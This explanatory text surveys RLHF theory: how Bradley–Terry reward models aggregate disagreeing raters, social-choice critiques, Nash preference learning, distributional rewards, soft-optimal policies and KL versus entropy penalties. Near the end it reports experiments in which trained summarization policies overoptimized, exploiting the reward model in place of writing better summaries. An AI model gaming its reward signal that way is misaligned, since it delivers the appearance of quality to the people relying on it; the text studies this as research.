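Most reward models see the prompt and the response but not who made the comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context. Examples are the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average success against all options. For m responses, the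 Borda count of y is

BC(y) = (1/m) Σ_{y′} p(y, y′),

where p(y, y′) is the share of pooled choices in which y beats y′, and p(y, y) = 1/2. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a free reward for each response.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, predicted wins equal observed wins, so

(1/m) Σ_{y′} σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = BC(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards so that a minimum exists, but the penalty does not affect the order.

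Their motivating example is an assistant for college applicants. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, while high-income students would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of raters have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the mention, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if each rater picks the answer that gives them more utility, 80% choose the one without the grant, so its fitted reward is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

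Borda count can also reject a response that has both the highest average utility and majority support. Suppose two groups assign these utilities to A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of raters) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (40% of raters) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Fitted reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the dataset, A would get the higher reward. Group 1 could also give A the highest reward by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Borda count is known to encourage this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF has the same problem.

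They also show that the order of rewards matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds independent errors with the same well-behaved distribution to the utility of every response. In general, though, no method can recover average utilities from such comparisons. For example, if the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.4, but every label would stay the same. Ignoring intensity is not always a flaw, since a system that favours whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

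### What social choice theory adds

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward fitting against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the resulting ranking to place one response above another whenever every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the result to be the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward class can express it. In the example with two groups, the fitted reward violates the second requirement because majorities support the order A, B, C and the fitted reward gives a different order. Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when each response's reward can be set independently.

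Ge and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood reward learning fails both requirements when rewards are linear in fixed features. They assume that each voter submits a complete ranking based on a personal linear reward and that all pairs count equally. The result covers a broad class of convex losses, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another such as hinge loss does not help.

The counterexample has six responses with two features each. Response F is at (0, 0) and a near-copy, F′, is at (−ε, δε), where ε and δ are small positive numbers. The other four are near (2, 1) and (1, 1). A majority of people like both features but care much more about the second, while a minority dislike the first. Both groups prefer F′ to F, but they disagree about all the larger differences between responses. If the majority is 60%, the Bradley–Terry weights that best fit those larger disagreements are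 about (0.27, 0) when ε is small. F′ then gets a reward about 0.27ε lower than F, even though everyone prefers F′. The pair has little influence on the fit because F and F′ are so similar that their predicted odds are nearly even under any moderate weights.

Ge and colleagues construct an alternative rule that satisfies both requirements. It ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, subject to unanimous preferences and to what a linear reward can express. Their work is theoretical, and they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. Neural reward models also learn their features, so they may be able to separate F from F′ where a linear model cannot.

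Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility. They assume that every user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))), where s controls how reliably users choose what they value more. Because choices are noisy, their frequencies carry some information about how strongly users prefer one option to another. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations and assuming unlimited data.

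Without any limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF is at most D², where

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^{−s})/(1 − e^{−s}).

It also grows at least in proportion to s. At s = 5, a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and D² is about 6.4. No method can guarantee a distortion below D, which is about 2.5 here, if each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses.

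A limit on KL divergence from the reference policy can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially in s. The following numbers, with s = 5, illustrate their construction:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (97%) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority (3%) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Raters prefer A to B 71% of the time. But they prefer B to C slightly more often than A to C (3.6% against 3.2%), because the minority strongly prefers B to C. If raters compare A and B with C 200 times as often as with each other, the fit gives B a higher reward than A. C has the highest reward, but if the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit keeps it rare after training. The policy then shifts probability from A to B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's.

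This failure occurs only when the compared responses are very different from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two distributions match. That case is closer to InstructGPT, whose comparisons mostly involved the reference model's own responses.

### Preference models without a score

If the problem is that one number per response cannot represent the comparisons, one solution is to model the comparisons directly. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts the probability P(y beats y′ | x). It can represent cycles, and with enough data and capacity it does not depend on how often raters saw each pair. Because there is no longer a reward to maximize, they look for a policy that no other policy beats:

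π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response is preferred wins. In the cycle, the solution without a KL penalty is to give each response with probability 1/3. That policy wins half the time against any opponent, whereas a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C. In the example with two groups, the solution is to always answer A, because A beats both alternatives.

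Munos and colleagues also show that reward maximization can be unstable near a preference cycle. In their example with three types of rater, a tiny change in the mix of types makes the reward-maximizing policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash solution changes gradually. This happens only without regularization. With a KL penalty, the policy stays near the reference for either mix because the rewards are nearly equal.

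Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplify the training by sampling several outputs from the current policy and rewarding each one by the share of the others it beats. On simulated control tasks, their method learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model.

For language models the evidence is less clear. In a summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, a language model judge preferred their best-performing variant to an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They caution that this is not a fair test of the two approaches, since the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) trained pairwise models that learned cycles perfectly, but the researchers had built those cycles by judging each pair on a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness.

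Nash learning has an advantage in theory. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds D, whatever the reference policy, KL limit or choice of pairs. But it does not protect a minority with strong preferences. In the Pell Grant example with 80% opposed, the unregularized Nash solution never mentions the grant.

### Distributions in place of single scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a reward model but have it predict a distribution of utilities for each response, for example by outputting a mean and a variance. The spread is meant to capture disagreement, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it need not shrink with more data.

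One experiment compared ordinary and distributional reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. On prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, the ordinary model preferred a harmful response to a safe one 25.1% of the time. The distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when scored by its mean, but only 13.4% when scored by a pessimistic value near the bottom of its predicted distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from penalizing disagreement. This makes sense when one objective is safety, but it could also suppress useful answers that only some people like. The experiment did not train policies on these reward models.

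The predicted distribution also depends on assumptions about its shape. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying the hidden types of rater in a population requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise comparisons alone are not enough.

### How badly real comparisons violate the model

Raters sometimes contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person scored an identical response to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. The search selected for large gaps, so the count does not show how often raters are inconsistent. Random inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choices as probabilistic.

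Predictive accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on pooled PRISM comparisons from 1,113 people, and the model predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. That figure does not show how much of the error comes from noise, disagreement or a poor model.

Cycles are easier to recognize, but finding them requires repeated judgments of the same pairs. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to find cycles is not evidence that there are none. Toyoda's test makes intransitivity the null hypothesis instead, but it assumes an equal number of comparisons for every pair, which preference datasets rarely have. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in language models' judgments of long answers, at rates from 4.7% for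 GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures are relevant when AI judges supply the labels, but they do not show how often people's preferences form cycles.

The largest recent test on human votes also provides the best evidence that a single score can be good enough. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between different models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. A correction roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

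Arena scores average over many prompts, so they require less of the model than scoring individual responses does. Stage 2 also uses the sizes of reward differences, which a ranking does not show. If the same pattern holds for responses, a reward model would underestimate differences between similar responses, and a policy's samples for one prompt are often similar.

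## Turning the reward into a policy: entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

Stage 2 takes the fitted reward as given, however well or badly it represents the raters. For a single prompt x, the task is to find the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r̂(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)).

In the running example, a policy that always answers C would maximise the first term alone. Once the penalty is included, moving away from the reference is worthwhile only if the reward gained exceeds the increase in the penalty. A few lines of algebra give the exact solution.

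### The soft-optimal policy

Both terms of J are averages over the responses that π produces. If we write the reward as β log exp(r̂/β), we can merge them into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β)) ].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution over responses. But its values add up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β),

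which is generally not 1. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, the soft-optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this into the sum leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x), π*(·|x)),

an identity that *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the only policy that maximizes J, and the maximum is β log Z(x).

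At β = 1, the weights in the example are 0.6 × 1 for A, 0.3 × 2 for B and 0.1 × 6 for C. All three equal 0.6, so Z = 1.8 and the soft-optimal policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Raters prefer C to A by six to one, which exactly offsets the fact that the reference produces A six times as often as C. Halving β squares the exponentials. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.6, 1.2 and 3.6, so Z = 5.4 and the policy is (1/9, 2/9, 2/3). The table compares it with three other policies at β = 0.5:

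| Policy for (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL(π, π_ref) | J(π) | KL(π, π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Soft-optimal (1/9, 2/9, 2/3) | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 1.79 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The soft-optimal policy has an objective of 1.35 − 0.5 × 1.01 ≈ 0.84, which equals 0.5 × ln 5.4. In every other row, the objective is lower than 0.84 by half the value in the last column.

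The solution is easiest to interpret as odds:

π*(y|x)/π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] · exp((r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′))/β).

The reward multiplies the reference odds between two responses by a factor that, for a given β, depends only on the difference in their rewards. At β = 1, this factor equals the fitted odds that raters prefer one response to the other. The constant c(x) cancels in the difference. The scale of the reward still matters because the policy depends on r̂/β. If early stopping leaves an unbeaten response 8 units ahead of another instead of 6, its odds against that response at β = 0.5 are e⁴ ≈ 55 times higher.

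*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that because the formula multiplies by π_ref, a response that the reference never produces stays at probability zero whatever its reward. Exact zeros are unusual because the output layer of a language model gives every token some probability. But a response that is ten times rarer than another under the reference still needs β ln 10 ≈ 2.3β more reward to end up equally likely.

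### Training within a limited class of policies

A neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution over responses. The identity for J holds for any policy, however, so it also applies within a limited class Π. The average of β log Z(x) over prompts is the same for every member of the class, and therefore

argmax over π in Π of E_x[J(π)] = argmin over π in Π of E_x[KL(π(·|x), π*(·|x))].

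Training within the class therefore finds the policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy π*. If the class contained only the reference, the uniform policy and the policy that always answers C, training would select the uniform policy at β = 0.5, because it has the highest J and the smallest divergence from π*. When prompts share parameters, training minimizes the average divergence across prompts, so the best available policy may do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

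Swamy and colleagues prove this equivalence twice, both times with β = 1. Their Lemma 2.1 uses a plain entropy bonus, so the target is proportional to exp(r̂), and Lemma A.1 adds the reference policy. The second target, which they call a mixture of the first target and the reference, is the normalized product of the two rather than an average. In the example, exp(r̂) alone gives (1/9, 2/9, 6/9). Multiplying by (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and normalizing gives equal probabilities, whereas an average would still favour C over B.

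The lemmas identify the best policy in the class, but training may not find it. J is strictly concave in the probabilities, since the expected reward is linear in them and the KL divergence is strictly convex. If we could adjust the probabilities directly, any local maximum would be the global one. When we adjust the parameters of a neural network instead, a local maximum may not be global.

### The same objective as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

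The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. Expanding the logarithm in the penalty gives

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r̂(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π(·|x)).

This is the standard objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the expected reward, with r̂ + β log π_ref as the reward. At β = 0.5, the modified rewards in the example are −0.26 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.64 for C. C is still best, but its lead over A has shrunk from 1.79 to 0.90. The soft-optimal policy has an expected modified reward of 0.42 and an entropy bonus of 0.42, which again add up to 0.84. With a uniform reference, β log π_ref would be the same for every response, so only r̂ and the entropy bonus would affect the choice of policy.

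Rafailov and colleagues write the objective in this form token by token. The reward at each token is β log π_ref for that token, plus r̂ at the last token. Dividing r̂ differently among the tokens does not change the optimum as long as each response's total stays the same, because every policy's expected return is then unchanged.

### Soft values and next-token probabilities

A language model generates one token at a time, so it needs the soft-optimal policy in the form of next-token probabilities. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far. By the chain rule, the probability of a next token a is the total probability under π* of all responses that begin with s and a, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Each total is a sum over continuations, which we can express through a soft value:

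V(s) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y|s) exp(r̂(x,y)/β).

The sum covers every complete response y that begins with s, and π_ref(y|s) is the probability that the reference finishes s in that way. At the prompt V equals β log Z(x), and for a finished response it equals the reward. The soft Q function gives the value after adding a token: Q(s,a) = V(s followed by a). Dividing one total by the other gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β),

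and because these probabilities must add up to 1,

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

These recursions, known as soft Bellman equations, let one start from finished responses and work backwards to the prompt. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) uses the same convention, with the reference inside the sum. Rafailov and colleagues instead add β log π_ref(a|s) to Q, which removes the reference from the last two formulas but leaves V and the policy unchanged.

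To try this on the example, suppose that responses A and C begin with the same token, u, and that B begins with a different token, v. The reference produces u with probability 0.7 and then continues to A with probability 6/7 and to C with probability 1/7. At β = 0.5:

| Text so far | Soft value |
|---|---|
| Prompt and u | 0.5 ln(6/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 36) = 0.5 ln 6 ≈ 0.90 |
| Prompt and v | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
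| Prompt only | 0.5 ln(0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.5 ln 5.4 ≈ 0.84 |

The soft-optimal policy therefore produces u with probability 0.7 × 6/5.4 = 7/9 and then continues to C with probability (1/7) × 36/6 = 6/7. The product is 2/3, the probability of C that we found before.

The reference nearly always continues from u to A, so its average reward after u is only 0.26. That is well below B's reward of 0.69, so judging the first token by this average would favour v. The soft value of u is higher because it accounts for the policy also changing its second token. At β = 1 the soft value of u is only 0.54, and the probability of u falls from 0.70 to 0.67. As *Soft Policy Optimization* notes, this kind of value lies between the reference's average reward and the maximum reward. For u, it approaches the average of 0.26 as β grows and the maximum of 1.79 as β approaches zero.

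A next-token probability must therefore summarize every possible continuation, including those the model will never generate. The reward model's task is easier because it scores one finished text at a time. Swamy and colleagues write the soft Q function for the plain entropy case as the logarithm of a sum of exp(r̂) over all completions, and observe that a model's next-token logits (its scores before normalization) are such a function. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is soft-optimal for some token-level reward. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) establish a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and energy-based models, which score whole sequences and normalize the scores. They identify this correspondence as a special case of the soft Bellman equation. A model that predicts only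 the next token can thus represent planning in principle, though learning the required values may be much harder than learning the reward.

The recursion also assigns credit to individual tokens. Rearranging the formula for π*(a|s) gives β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the soft advantage of the token. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the advantages add up to r̂(x,y) − β log Z(x). For C this total is 0.95, of which choosing u contributes 0.05 and continuing from u to C contributes 0.90. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* cautions that a judgment of the finished text does not by itself determine how to divide the reward among tokens. Here the division also depends on the reference policy and β.

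Some methods train on these equations directly. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy and a value function are optimal if they satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every prefix. They train a network for each to reduce violations of the equation. Using the value network to guide the search for solutions improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to a relative 17.9% over always choosing the most likely token. The reward was based on whether the answer was correct, so the experiment did not test rewards learned from preferences.

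One can also impose the condition only on whole responses. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two approaches. The token-level loss squares the violation at each token and sums the squares, which requires a soft value for every prefix. The response-level loss sums the violations and then squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, so this loss requires only the final reward and the soft value of the prompt. Both losses have the same optimal policy if the model can fit it exactly.

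### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the soft-optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and Z(x) is the normalizing constant. The likelihood is the probability of an event O, meaning roughly that the output is optimal, and they set P(O|y) = exp(r̂(x,y)/β). A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the policy.

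In the example at β = 1, this gives likelihoods of 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying them by the prior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives 0.1 in each case, so the posterior is uniform. Updating this posterior with the same likelihoods gives (1/9, 2/9, 2/3), which is the policy for β = 0.5, because halving β has the same effect as applying the likelihoods twice.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the posterior is close to an ordinary conditional probability. *Soft Policy Optimization* gives a program a reward of 0 if it passes all its tests and −1 if it does not. At β = 0.1, the likelihoods are 1 and about 0.00005, so the soft-optimal policy is nearly the reference policy restricted to programs that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

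Bayesian posteriors are often impossible to compute exactly. Variational inference approximates a posterior by choosing a distribution from a manageable family, and it does so by maximizing a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence. In this case the evidence is O, its log probability is log Z(x) and the bound is J(π)/β:

log Z(x) ≥ E_{y∼π}[r̂(x,y)/β] − KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)).

The gap between the two sides is KL(π, π*), by the same identity as before. Stage 2 training is therefore variational inference, with the language model as the approximating family.

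The equivalence between the soft-optimal policy and the posterior depends on text generation having deterministic transitions. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is exact inference when transitions are deterministic, but only variational inference when they are random. For example, a language model that calls a search engine chooses the query but not the results. Conditioning on a high reward would also make favourable results more probable for a given query, which no policy can do.

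Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates two decisions that reinforcement learning combines: which distribution we want and how to approximate it. A poor model can then result from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one. They also question whether reinforcement learning is a suitable framework at all. They point out that maximizing reward without a KL term makes a language model degenerate, and that a method outside reinforcement learning, which minimizes the forward KL divergence to a target, works about as well as RLHF.

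This is a good reason to consider other ways of approximating π*, but the answer for stage 2 is the same because the two descriptions define the same optimization problem. The likelihood is also unusual because nobody has observed the event O, and the developer decides how strongly it counts by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

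They also do not explain why, empirically, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The closed form suggests a partial explanation. If the rewards of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation d, the soft-optimal policy's expected reward is d²/β higher than the reference's, and its KL divergence from the reference is d²/(2β²). The gain is therefore d times the square root of twice the divergence. This explanation is only partial because the policies midway through training need not be soft-optimal for any β.

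### Why one cannot simply sample from the formula

Computing the weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) for a given response takes only one pass through the reference model and one through the reward model. Sampling responses in proportion to their weights is hard. As *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes, Z(x) is a sum over all possible sentences, and generating token by token would require a similar sum at every prefix. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) avoids computing Z(x) by using the formula to express rewards in terms of policies. Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from their difference in reward.

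Rejection sampling also avoids the sum. It draws a response from the reference and keeps it with probability exp((r̂ − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses follow π* exactly. In the example at β = 0.5, A is kept with probability 1/36, B with probability 1/9 and C always, so 15% of draws are kept. For realistic text, r_max is unknown and the acceptance rate can be too low to be practical. At β = 0.05, which Swamy and colleagues used in their DPO experiments, a response whose reward is 2 below the maximum is kept with probability e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁸.

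In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) use a more efficient method, sequential Monte Carlo. A fixed language model runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At intervals, the method copies attempts with a high estimated soft value and drops those with a low one. With exact soft values, the result approaches π* as the number of attempts grows. The team did not have exact values, so they trained a separate network to provide estimates. For simplicity, they trained it to predict the average future reward instead of the soft value. The two can differ a lot (0.26 and 0.90 for the token u in the example), but training on the soft value brought no clear benefit in their tests.

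On three simulated tasks (online shopping, science experiments and crafting), this method did better than prompting alone. With enough computation, it also outperformed models trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but it has to repeat the search for every new task, whereas training changes the model once.

### Policy-gradient training

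RLHF usually approximates π* by gradient ascent on J. The policy now has parameters θ. Since the KL divergence is an average log ratio, J is the average of a penalized reward:

R(y) = r̂(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This is how Korbak and colleagues turn the objective back into ordinary reward maximization, although the reward now changes whenever the policy does. Differentiating the average gives two terms, one for the change in how often each response occurs and one for the change in R itself:

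∇J = E_{y∼π_θ}[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] − β E_{y∼π_θ}[∇log π_θ(y|x)].

The second term is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. An algorithm can therefore treat R(y) as a fixed number. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes each one more or less probable in proportion to R(y), all without computing Z(x). Because the gradients add up to zero, subtracting a baseline such as the average of R leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and it reduces the random variation between samples.

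Suppose we start from the example's reference policy, with β = 0.5 and one adjustable logit for each response. The average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.39. B's reward is 0.31 above it, C's is 1.40 above it and A's is 0.39 below it. An update with the exact gradient and a step size of 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to (0.517, 0.358, 0.125). C's probability rises by only 0.025 despite its large advantage, because the expected gradient weights each response by how often the current policy produces it. If the policy never sampled C, C's reward would never affect the updates.

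At the optimum, R(y) equals β log Z(x) ≈ 0.84 for all three responses, so none is better than the baseline and the policy can't be improved. Testing whether a trained policy's responses to the same prompt have equal penalized rewards can therefore reveal that it isn't optimal, without knowing Z(x). The test can't confirm that a policy is optimal, because it covers only sampled responses. A policy that always answers C would pass with a penalized reward of 0.64.

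Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, also limits how much each round of updates can change the probabilities of sampled tokens. A second network, the critic, provides the baseline by predicting the penalized reward from each prefix onward, which is the final score minus the remaining token penalties. If training succeeded completely, these predictions would equal the soft values V(s), because V(s) is the soft-optimal policy's average penalized reward from prefix s onward.

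Small changes in how developers apply the penalty can change what they optimize. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two estimates of the KL divergence. One is the log ratio that appears in R. The other adds ρ − 1 to it for each token, where ρ is π_ref's probability for the token divided by π_θ's. Both estimates have the correct average, and the second usually varies less. Developers can subtract either one from the reward, as above, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly:

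| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages zero, unstable training |
| Log ratio + ρ − 1 | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

Adding the log ratio to the loss leaves only the gradient term whose average is zero, so it adds random noise to the policy's updates instead of a penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, adds the second estimate to the loss. The average gradient at each prefix is then that of KL(π_ref, π_θ) over the next token, the forward divergence rather than the reverse one. Training can still be stable, but its exact target is no longer the soft-optimal policy derived above.

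Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Configurations with the correct gradient produced models that did better on both mathematics and college science questions, which were outside the training data. The reward was an automatic check of the answer, so these results concern the penalty, not learned rewards. None of the four configurations gives the correct gradient when an older version of the policy generated the responses, which is common in large training systems that generate text and update the model at the same time.

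## Plain entropy, closeness to a reference model, and the strength of the penalty

Researchers use the term "entropy-regularized" for two different objectives. One adds a bonus for randomness, β H(π), to the expected reward. The other subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, β KL(π, π_ref). If there are N possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of 1/N, then

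KL(π, π_ref) = log N − H(π).

If the reference model is uniform over N possible responses, the KL-penalized and entropy-regularized objectives differ only by the constant β log N and have the same solution. With any other reference, the KL penalty also adds β log π_ref to the reward, which disfavors responses that the reference rarely produces. A plain entropy bonus rewards randomness regardless of which responses the policy produces.

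### Why the uniform distribution is a poor prior for text

Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose fluent English leaves about 20 plausible choices for each token, out of the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary. Among strings of 24 tokens, gibberish outnumbers fluent text by about 4 × 10⁸¹ to one. The entropy-regularized optimum would produce fluent text half the time only if its reward were about 188β higher than that of gibberish, and each further token would add 7.8β to the required gap. We can't rely on a reward model to provide this gap, since raters compared fluent responses and never judged gibberish. A pretrained reference model solves this problem because it gives gibberish almost no probability.

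A uniform prior also favours longer strings. There are 50,257 times as many strings of 25 tokens as of 24, so a uniform distribution over all strings up to some maximum length puts more than 99.99% of its probability on strings of the maximum length.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained two models with a plain entropy bonus and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with the entropy bonus, compared with about 7 with a KL penalty, and the text it produced with the bonus did not read like human writing. For the larger Llama-2-7B, the figures were only 7.15 and 5.48. Training starts from a fluent model and may stop long before it reaches the optimum, so the model can stay fluent even when the optimal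 policy would not be.

### Both penalties in one experiment

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared the two penalties by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset. Both versions used RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. One version subtracted 0.05 log(π/π_ref) from the reward model's score, and the other subtracted (β/|y|) log π, with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. Dividing by the length |y| keeps the policy from getting a larger entropy bonus just by writing more.

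GPT-4o-mini compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table shows which runs overoptimized, meaning that they exploited the reward model instead of writing better summaries:

| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
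| Pythia 6.9B | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

At the lower learning rate, the 1B model had a higher win rate than the supervised model it started from. But it did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so the lower rate, rather than the entropy bonus, kept training stable. None of the 2.8B runs with an entropy bonus beat the supervised model. Across the experiments, the bonus shrank in stable runs and grew in runs that overoptimized.

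Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy bonus not pulling the policy back toward the reference. Suppose both the policy and the reference give an unusual token a probability of 0.001. When the policy samples it, the log ratio is zero, so there is no KL penalty, but the entropy bonus is 6.9 before multiplying by its coefficient. If training then raises the policy's probability for the token to 0.1, the KL penalty becomes 4.6 each time the token appears, while the entropy bonus is still positive, at 2.3. Limiting the size of each update did not make up for this. Even with a clipping range of 10⁻⁴ instead of the usual 0.2, successive versions of the 2.8B policy moved further apart until training overoptimized.

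They also reversed the sign of the entropy bonus, so that the policy received more reward for predictable text. This stabilized the 1B model at the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for two of the six coefficients, and with a coefficient of 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. No coefficient gave a stable improvement for the 2.8B model. The 1B result suggests that the entropy bonus contributes to the failure, but the 2.8B result shows that removing or reversing it is not enough.

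The evidence comes from only one task, one family of fairly weak models and a single random seed per setting, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The two penalties also differ in strength. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum length, the largest entropy coefficient gives log π a weight of 0.5/53 ≈ 0.009, less than a fifth of its weight in the KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a weak entropy bonus does not protect against overoptimization, but it provides less evidence about a strong one. The argument about gibberish gives little reason to expect a strong bonus to do better.

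### SimPO as an offline entropy method

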